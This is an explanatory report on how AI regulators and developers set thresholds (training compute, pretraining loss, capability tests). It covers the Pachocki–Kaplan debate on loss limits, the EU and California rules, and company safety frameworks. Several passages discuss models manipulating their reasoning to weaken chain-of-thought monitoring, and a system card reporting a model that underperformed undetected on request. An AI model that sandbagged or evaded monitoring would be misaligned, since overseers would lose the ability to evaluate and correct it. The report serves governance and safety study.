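Both of Epoch AI's counts treat a model and its later versions as one, so a law that treated heavily modified versions as new models would cover more models. The forecast also includes only models that are notable in some way, such as for their performance or number of users. This makes little difference near the frontier but excludes many models far below it. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable.

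### A threshold that follows the largest model

One way to keep the number of covered models from growing is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which this rule would roughly do.

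In mid-2025 the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Grok-3, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical compute estimate, 6 were above that level. GPT-4 was below it, even though it was the model European legislators had most clearly meant to include.

A relative threshold has its own drawbacks. A model can leave the regulated category because another company trained a bigger one, even though its own abilities haven't changed. Developers can't be sure of the threshold in advance if their rivals keep their training runs secret. If the largest run is wasteful, the threshold rises for everyone. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the overall trend in frontier training runs, which would make it less sensitive to any single model.

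Hooker would go further and tie the threshold to a percentile of the models released each year, using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Unlike a threshold set a factor of ten below the largest model, a percentile would cover more models whenever more were released, even if the additional ones were all small. If regulators covered the top 5 per cent, they would have 5 models to examine in a year with 100 releases and 50 in a year with 1,000.

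### Should a fixed threshold go up or down?

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of r each year, a threshold that is meant to track that ability must fall tenfold in

t = ln 10 ÷ ln r years

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the estimate that MIRI cites, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. At a fivefold annual rate, that would take 1.4 years. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls faster, but that figure is not directly comparable because it concerns the price of running models and includes cheaper hardware. The true rate for training compute is uncertain enough that any schedule for lowering a threshold would be partly a guess.

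Even at the slower rate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP set in December 2023 would have had to fall 27-fold by December 2026, to about 3.7 × 10^23, to keep covering the same level of ability. A training run of that size costs about $260,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The lowered threshold would cover hundreds of models, many of them from universities and small companies.

Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because the danger from a given ability may shrink as defenders get the same tools and institutions adapt. Regulators may also have reason to raise a threshold if they learn that the models it covers are harmless, or if they have too few staff to examine them all. Cheaper hardware also brings in more developers, but Heim and Koessler point out that it doesn't change what a given amount of compute can produce.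 A government that raises the threshold because there are more developers therefore accepts more risk in exchange for a lighter burden.

The direction depends mostly on what the threshold is supposed to follow. A threshold that follows the largest training runs has to rise about fourfold a year, and one that follows a fixed level of ability has to fall about threefold. Two regulators who both started at 10^25 would after two years have thresholds of

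10^25 × 4^2 = 1.6 × 10^26

10^25 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24

which differ by a factor of 144. The first regulator is looking for abilities that nobody has seen before, and the second is trying to keep track of an ability already thought dangerous. No single number can do both jobs for long.

The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the first aim. Erben and colleagues accordingly recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26, since 10^25 would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They wrote the study for the Commission's research service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. By Epoch AI's figures, the change would have cut the number of models above the threshold from 33 to 2 in mid-2025, but about 30 models would be above the new threshold by the start of 2027, about a year and a half later.

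### Who can change the numbers

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The Commission has said it might adjust the number or add thresholds. The Act sets no timetable, and the number was unchanged as of July 2026. Erben and colleagues recommend a review twice a year, and Heim and Koessler wanted the American thresholds reviewed at least every couple of months.

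California's legislature wrote the 10^26 threshold into the text of SB 53, so only the legislature can change it. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. South Korea's government can change its threshold more easily because the number is in a decree.

A slow procedure does less harm in the EU than it would elsewhere, because the Commission can also correct individual mistakes through designations and rebuttals under Article 52. But each correction takes staff time, and the number of cases will grow as the threshold ages.

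### Other ways to choose

Effective compute would automatically adjust for better algorithms. If a developer used 4 × 10^24 operations and methods six times as efficient as those of a reference year, the model's effective compute would be 2.4 × 10^25, which is above a threshold of 10^25. Heim and Koessler suggest that a good version of this measure, based on an agreed basket of tests, could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

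Effective compute is only as useful as the performance measure used to calculate it. If the measure is average error in predicting text, effective compute is a poor indicator of particular dangers. If the measure is a set of capability tests, effective compute is a capability score expressed in FLOP, and developers can manipulate it in the same ways as the tests. Publishing it could also reveal how far a company's algorithms had advanced. Heim and Koessler think it is better suited to internal use by companies, such as deciding when to pause training and test a model.

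Unlike compute, the number of users shows how many people a model's failure could affect. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a user threshold, imposing stricter duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But even a single user could misuse a model for a biological weapon, and nobody knows the number of users before release. Heim and Koessler would therefore use the number of users to supplement compute, not replace it.

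In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. The rules would apply to a company based on its own characteristics, such as its spending on AI research and development. They could then cover its security, its internal use of unreleased models and its general handling of risk, and they would not lapse just because its next model used less training compute.

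The approach would also reduce the regulator's workload. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers, and a company's later models would not increase the number of companies under supervision. The regulator also would not have to decide which operations to count or when a modified model becomes a new one.

However, a spending threshold is also a proxy, and it has different errors. It would miss a small company that cheaply produced a dangerous model by distillation, and it could catch a large one that spent its money on harmless systems. It also doesn't identify which of a company's models need testing. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue condition, which reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models. A law that applied if either condition were met would do the opposite, and would cover a rich company whose best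 model fell below the compute threshold.

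## Could thresholds be set on how well a model predicts text?

Training compute measures how much computation a developer used to train a model, so a compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. Pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, measures one aspect of the trained model's performance. If better algorithms or cleaner data let a company train a stronger base model with the same compute, the loss falls, so a threshold on loss accounts for the improvement without anyone revising it. Developers also track loss throughout training, so they could stop a run that was about to reach a limit.

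In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed limits of this kind and published OpenAI's figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, replied in December with Anthropic's figures and three objections.

### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss is also called cross-entropy loss. For a text of t tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ to the correct second token, and so on, it is

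L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_t) ÷ t

and the perplexity is

e^L

Loss and perplexity carry the same information. A loss of about 0.69, for example, corresponds to a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

### Models that split text differently

Loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the 12 characters of "red tomatoes" equally well, but model B uses shorter tokens:

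| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | red, tomatoes | red, tom, ato, es |
| Probability given to each token | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability given to the whole text | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Loss per token | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Loss per byte | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Model B appears twice as good because it spreads the same total error over twice as many tokens. Dividing the total by the number of bytes removes the difference, since the text takes up 12 bytes however a model splits it. Another solution is to convert one model's loss to the other's tokens:

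converted loss of B = loss of B × (B's number of tokens ÷ A's number of tokens)

Here that gives 0.69 × 4 ÷ 2, or 1.39, the same as model A.

Taylor and McCoy used the second method on 18 open models, which they tested on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. The tokenizer for the Mixtral models, made by the French company Mistral, produced 13.8 per cent more tokens than Llama 3's. Before conversion, Mixtral 8x7B looked better than Google's Gemma 3 27B, with a perplexity of 4.10 against 4.74. After conversion to Llama's tokens, Gemma looked better, with 4.90 against Mixtral's 4.99.

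Effects of this size would matter a lot under Pachocki's proposal. A model with a loss of 0.76 per token would score 0.70 if its tokenizer produced 8.6 per cent more tokens, even though its abilities would be the same. When Davidmanheim raised this problem for Anthropic's models, several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is easy, which is true when the models are scored on the same text.

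Agreeing on which text to use is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, and one company's code may be more predictable than the other's. A shared test would need text that no model had seen in training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* solved this for a group of open models by using only text newer than their training data. A regulator could collect new text in the same way each year, but would also have to score some old models on it to check that it was no easier than the previous year's.

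### What OpenAI proposed

Pachocki argues that most techniques in AI development use intelligence that comes from pre-training. He describes pre-training as building a compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. Dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the number of bits needed per token. On OpenAI's code, this number has fallen from 1.43 with GPT-3.5 to about 1.10.

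KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the losses that Pachocki published and the abilities he associates with them:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | large gains in computer security and mathematics |
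| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | unknown |

Tests of particular skills soon become useless because models reach the top scores. OpenAI, by contrast, has measured loss with the same code since GPT-3.5, and Pachocki thinks falling loss has been a reliable sign of new abilities. When OpenAI's researchers switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

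Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. This is why he wants the common limits, which he would base on loss "and other measurements". Developers would set the next limit once they reached the monitoring milestone attached to the first.

His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In that method, people or other models look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Two months earlier, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) had explained why OpenAI could rely on this method less and less. Models' reasoning increasingly overlaps with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pre-training makes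 them much smarter even without written reasoning.

If lower loss lets models do more without visible reasoning, it adds directly to the problem that the milestone is meant to solve. It therefore makes sense to hold loss steady until developers have another way to monitor what models are doing, a rationale that a general limit on capability would lack.

The proposal does not specify the first limit, how to measure it, or how to enforce it. OpenAI employees stressed that Pachocki wasn't making a specific proposal. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the general idea. They called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards in place before developers pass each limit. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".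 The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that their statement names no outside verifier or government overseer. The pause is some evidence that OpenAI would accept a limit that put it at a competitive disadvantage, but rivals could not easily check whether it was complying.

### The acceleration of 2026

Cotra and Denain analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the losses and found that the slope changed in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

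Starting from 0.76, loss would take 2.7 years to reach 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one. However, the later rate is based on less than a year of data, and METR left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

The rapid fall may partly reflect OpenAI catching up after a delay. In *gw's Shortform*, the online commentator gw (2026) criticised METR for not considering that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. By this account, the company fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use. The fall would slow once OpenAI had used up this backlog. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but the timing fits, and the possibility is a good reason not to extend METR's steeper line far into the future.

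Part of the change could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports three concerns:

- OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of unseen code for the test.
- OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this.
- Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

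If the new tokenizer produced fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, the models after GPT-4 would look worse than they were, and some of the flat stretch before 2026 would be an artifact of the switch. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain a change of slope in 2026. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov's results are mild evidence against this, because he got similar results with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, though he studied different models.

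Loss fell seven times as fast, but indices that combine many capability tests show no matching acceleration, so it is risky to use the size of a gap in loss as a measure of the gap in ability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in a note on 5 December that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The indices score models that may write thousands of tokens before answering, while loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time. A change in how much models gain from writing more could therefore keep a change in loss from showing in the scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

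### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan shares Pachocki's main worry, that AI could start to improve itself without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. He published Anthropic's curve so that others could compare the trends. Loss falls over time at both companies, but because each uses its own code, readers can compare only the slopes of the two curves, not their heights.

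Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't register what happens in reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his comparison of four OpenAI models, which sets their losses against their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

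The first three models have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. The score differences are smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit forbidding models with a loss below 0.90, just under GPT-4's 0.91, it would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, although o3 was the more capable model. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes from OpenAI's chart that pre-training changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the limit would have missed most of OpenAI's progress until 2026.

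The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from reinforcement learning alone, because o1 and o3 also use far more inference compute than GPT-4o to reason at length before answering. This makes little difference for a limit on loss, since loss doesn't measure the effect of either.

Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its loss. His proposal mentions other measurements, so it could include a limit on capability after reinforcement learning. He could also reply that reinforcement learning achieves more when it starts from a better base model. The four models are not evidence against that claim, but they show that a limit on loss alone is not enough to limit capability.

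### Keeping the number up

A loss threshold would reverse a developer's usual incentive, because the developer would want its model to score worse on the official test without being worse in practice. Kaplan's second objection is that how a company organises its training or formats the test can change the result.

Ivanov gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet it could be arbitrarily capable otherwise. A subtler trick would be to multiply every probability by 0.95 and assign the remaining 5 per cent to meaningless tokens. This raises the loss by

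−ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05

A model with a true loss of 0.69, inside the range that worries Pachocki, would then have a measured loss of 0.74. Its ranking of the real tokens would stay the same, and the developer could filter out the meaningless tokens when running the model.

An auditor with access to the model could spot that trick by filtering them out too. It would be harder to catch a developer that held back some of its best data until after the official measurement and then used it in what it called post-training. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify when pre-training ends, but developers can draw that line more or less where they like.

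Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, though a developer willing to deliberately worsen its model's score on a known text could do so trivially. Capability tests have a similar weakness. Kaplan suggests that scrutiny by regulators might deter such manipulation. Auditors would also need the right to choose the test text and run the measurement themselves, because a developer who controls both can produce almost any score.

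### Would reinforcement learning be more dangerous?

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pre-training would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

Pachocki's September essay offers some support for this. He warns that a model with generally well-aligned thoughts can learn to bend them as needed to reach a goal if developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives. More reinforcement learning on a fixed base model would increase this training pressure.

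On the other hand, monitors can read the reasoning of a model that gets its ability from writing out long chains of thought, while a model with a better base can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A cap on loss would therefore slow the growth of unwritten reasoning, but it might also lead to heavier training that makes written reasoning less accurate. Which effect is larger depends on whether written reasoning remains an accurate record under that training, and this could differ between companies with different training methods. A limit on loss would be safer if it came with a limit on the finished model's capability or with rules for reinforcement learning.

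Kaplan proposes using several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and others, and both evaluators working inside the companies and independent testers would do the checks. Anthropic had already published related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

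Kaplan's measures are closer than Pachocki's to what both men fear. If a model with unremarkable loss did most of a company's research, Kaplan's measures would show it but Pachocki's would not. Kaplan's are also harder to define, because two companies could count AI's share of research quite differently, whereas everyone uses the same formula for loss. A reasonable system could use loss to forecast trouble during training and Kaplan's measures to check for it afterwards.

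### How much a cap would slow progress

Ivanov tried to estimate how fast models would improve if their loss stayed the same. He collected 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted an equation of the form

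capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The score was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The coefficient c shows how much better a newer model is than an older one with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so models at fixed loss improved

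6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52 per cent

as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years, models under the cap would gain about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov notes that a cap might still be worth setting, and half speed may even be the right amount of slowing.

The equation accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, but Ivanov is unsure how far it applies to closed models. It also describes a period in which companies were free to improve both pre-training and later training. Under a cap, they would move researchers and chips from pre-training to later training, and capability at fixed loss would probably rise faster than 6.9 points a year. Half is therefore an upper limit on the slowdown. Kaplan's third objection weakens the case for a cap, because the shift to reinforcement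 learning could make progress more dangerous and also reduce the slowdown.

A cap also wouldn't stop companies from learning how to pre-train better models. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that better algorithms would accumulate under the cap, so progress could jump when it ended or when a rival stole the methods. He would rather limit compute or delay the release of models. Such a jump might resemble the one in gw's account of OpenAI in 2026, where research from two slow years took effect within months.

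### Choosing the first limit

Even if developers agreed on the text, the tokenizer correction and the auditors, they would still need a reason to choose a threshold of 0.70 rather than 0.75 or 0.65.

Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from earlier progress. The model that began solving open mathematical problems had a loss of 0.76, so reaching the range would take a further drop of 0.06 to 0.08. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was also about 0.08, and it is reasonable to expect new abilities from another step of this size. That is a reason to be careful at any loss below 0.76, but it doesn't show that something dangerous begins at 0.70.

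Justifying a particular loss threshold would require evidence connecting loss to abilities. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for this connection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by training models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well if they used the same kind of data, tokenizer and design. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value, and then began to improve.

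This is encouraging for a limit on loss, because it suggests that some abilities start to appear at a particular loss. However, researchers found those points by training models on both sides of them. For an ability that no model has yet, they would have to predict the point, and nobody has a good record of doing so. The result also concerns pre-trained models, and reinforcement learning can produce an ability at a loss where the base model shows none.

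No one knows how low loss can go. Some of what people write is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so loss has a floor, and only the error above it is avoidable. The closer loss is to the floor, the larger the share of avoidable error that a given fall removes. Suppose loss on OpenAI's code falls from 0.76 to 0.70. That would remove 38 per cent of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 13 per cent if it is 0.30. A threshold that treats equal falls in loss as equally important could therefore be much too permissive.

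A better starting point would be the reason Pachocki gives for stopping at all, which is that people may lose the ability to monitor models. Developers could derive a limit from it in four steps:

1. Choose tasks that would be dangerous if a model could do them unobserved, such as sabotaging a safety test.
2. Measure how well models with different losses do these tasks without writing down any reasoning.
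3. Estimate the loss at which they would start to succeed.
4. Set the limit at a somewhat higher loss, to allow for errors in measurement and for improvements from later training.

The resulting threshold would follow from a stated danger, and developers could correct it as new models provided more data. They would have to repeat the process for each company's training methods, and do so often, because Ivanov's results suggest that newer models are more capable than older ones with the same loss.

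Until someone does this work, the most defensible limit is the lowest loss that developers have already studied closely, which for OpenAI might be about 0.76. The justification would be that we don't know what models can do at lower losses, similar to the European Commission's defence of 10^25. This limit would immediately stop further pre-training progress. At METR's faster rate, OpenAI would take about five months to reach a limit of 0.70, and it could use that time to look for new abilities and work on monitoring.

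The downside of either choice depends on the milestone. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a limit meant to last for months could last for years, and companies would have a growing incentive to accept a weak successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would therefore need to agree, before any of them reached the limit, on how to test the successor and who decides whether it has passed.

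## How do developers set capability thresholds and decide that one has been crossed?

To set a capability threshold, developers start with a harm, work out which ability would make it more likely, and then look for tests of that ability. Limits on computation or prediction error start from something easy to measure, and whoever sets them must then connect it to a danger. Starting from the harm gives a capability threshold a clearer justification than a number of operations can have. But someone must still judge whether a particular model has the ability, often from tests that don't settle the question.

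### From a harm to a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets two levels for each danger it tracks, High and Critical. Its levels for cyberattacks illustrate the steps:

1. **Choose a harm.** OpenAI considers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, impossible to realise with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy.
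2. **Model how it would come about.** Attackers might use a model to launch many more attacks than defenders can handle.
3. **Find the bottleneck.** Attacks require skilled people to find flaws in software and turn them into working tools, so the ability to watch for is automating that work.
4. **Describe the level.** A model is High if, for example, it can attack "reasonably hardened targets" from start to finish. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.
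5. **Choose tests.** Every covered model takes a set of automated tests. OpenAI can add slower "deep dives", such as probing by experts or laboratory studies.
6. **Set a score.** For each automated test, OpenAI decides in advance on an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached the level.
7. **Attach safeguards.** A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

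The third step matters most for the justification. The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assumes that the main barrier to making them is scarce expertise, held by perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use it in place of such a specialist. If the main barrier were instead materials or laboratory skill, a model could cross the threshold but add little danger.

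The sixth step adds another proxy, because a test score is a proxy for an ability, which is itself a proxy for a risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, therefore weighs the scores with all the other evidence and may ask for a closer investigation (a "deep dive"). This protects against bad tests, but outsiders can't tell from the framework alone which results would put a model over the threshold.

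### When tests mislead

A developer can underestimate a model by allowing it too few attempts at each task. If a model solves a task in 5 per cent of its attempts, it scores 5 per cent on a test that allows one attempt. But an attacker who can recognise a right answer and tries 50 times has about a 92 per cent chance of success.

Elicitation means drawing out as much of a model's ability as possible. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy changelog that some tests in the policy's first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as generating many answers and keeping the best. It thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the most capable settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may find a better technique after release.

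Tests can also become too easy. A model that fails textbook questions about viruses can't guide a novice through making one, so a low score on a quick test is good evidence of safety. A model with a high score may or may not be able to guide the novice, so developers then need harder tests, which take longer to build and run.

A third problem is that a model may underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without being detected when testers told it to. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can either find a method that overcomes such behaviour or assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do. The second response is safe, but if the assumed limit is above the threshold, ordinary testing cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

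### Early-warning margins

Developers test models at intervals, so a model may cross a threshold between two tests. They can allow for this by setting a warning score below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls such a score an alert threshold. A model that reaches it could reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the dangerous level.

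Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, put a number on the margin. A model that passed was supposed to remain below the threshold even if its effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms, grew sixfold. In one of its examples, Anthropic assumes that effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts

ln 6 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years

or almost ten months. If AI began to speed up AI research and the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the margin would last less than five months. A developer that tested every six months would then be too late. Testing whenever effective compute has grown by a set factor avoids this problem, and Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase.

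The same 2024 revision dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic had found that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. It now relied on rough estimates. The margin had looked more rigorous than it was, but dropping it left outsiders with one less thing they could check.

### Three frameworks and the European tiers

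The three companies' frameworks cover similar dangers, but they draw the lines in different places:

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help to novices | Enough help to low- or medium-resourced actors to add severe expected harm |
| New weapons | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat | No separate level |
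| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | Replaces all research staff, or AI progress doubles | High: like a good assistant for every researcher. Critical: progress five times as fast | Substantial acceleration, or automation of any research team |
| Other | Sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings | Areas for research, without thresholds | Harmful manipulation |

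OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels for AI research are specific enough to compare. OpenAI's Critical level requires a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's level requires only a doubling of the rate of progress, if automation is a plausible cause. A company whose rate of progress tripled because of automation would be above Anthropic's level and below OpenAI's. Each company also has an alternative condition that a model could meet first. Anthropic's is that a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

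The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. It requires them to define *risk tiers* for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though a developer may add other criteria, such as a model's tendency to misbehave. At least one tier must be higher than any the developer's model has reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin for tests that fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, other testing errors, and safeguards that may fail.

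The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lets developers set the level of each tier. A company may keep separate documents for legal compliance and its own policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is its public summary under the code. It overlaps with the company's Preparedness Framework but does not replace it. Anthropic's own policy has no cyberattack threshold, but the company addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance framework.

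### Starting from a tolerated probability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, propose that developers first decide what probability of a given harm is tolerable, then use this to help choose the capability level at which safeguards are required. None of the three companies derives its levels from a stated probability of harm.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a developer will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its model enables a biological catastrophe. Let N be the number of serious attempts a year, b the share that safeguards block, and p the extra chance of success that the model gives each remaining attempt. For small probabilities, the yearly risk is about

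N × (1 − b) × p

With 20 attempts a year and no safeguards, the risk reaches the limit when p is 1 in 200,000. With safeguards that block 95 per cent of attempts, it does so when p is 1 in 10,000. The developer would look for the level of ability that corresponds to each value. The first level would be the threshold for adding the safeguards, and the second would be the point at which they were no longer enough.

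Errors in the estimates multiply. If the developer underestimates both the number of attempts and the chance of success by a factor of ten, the risk could be 100 times higher than it thought. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose that developers use the tolerated probability to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds, rather than direct risk estimates, for each release decision. Their reason is that developers can test abilities more reliably than they can estimate risks.

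Other industries do state numerical limits on risk. American and European aviation regulators expect each kind of failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, that is about once a century for each kind of failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident that damages a reactor's core in 10,000 years of operation, or one a century for 100 reactors. Engineers can check designs against these limits because they know how often pumps, valves and sensors fail, and can calculate how the failures combine.

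AI developers have no comparable record, as the Frontier Model Forum has pointed out. Unlike a valve failure, the risk also depends on people who want to do harm and who adapt to safeguards. Reputation is probably a third reason, since a company that published a tolerated chance of mass death would have to defend it in public. OpenAI has set a numerical threshold for the severity of harm but not for its probability, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

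The lack of data is a better reason to treat risk estimates as imprecise than to avoid stating a tolerance, because a tolerance is a choice about how much risk to accept. Without a stated tolerance, a developer can't easily show that it treats weapons and cyberattacks consistently, and two people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about whether a risk is "sufficiently" small.

### Claude Opus 4: a threshold nobody could rule out

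Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In May 2025 its models ran under ASL-2, and ASL-3 was required for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was safe enough for ASL-2, but could apply ASL-3 without showing that the model was dangerous.

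On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having concluded that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, because the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had improved. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, and it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

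The new safeguards included classifiers, separate models that scan conversations and block dangerous material about weapons. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's parameters, which would slow any attempt to steal them.

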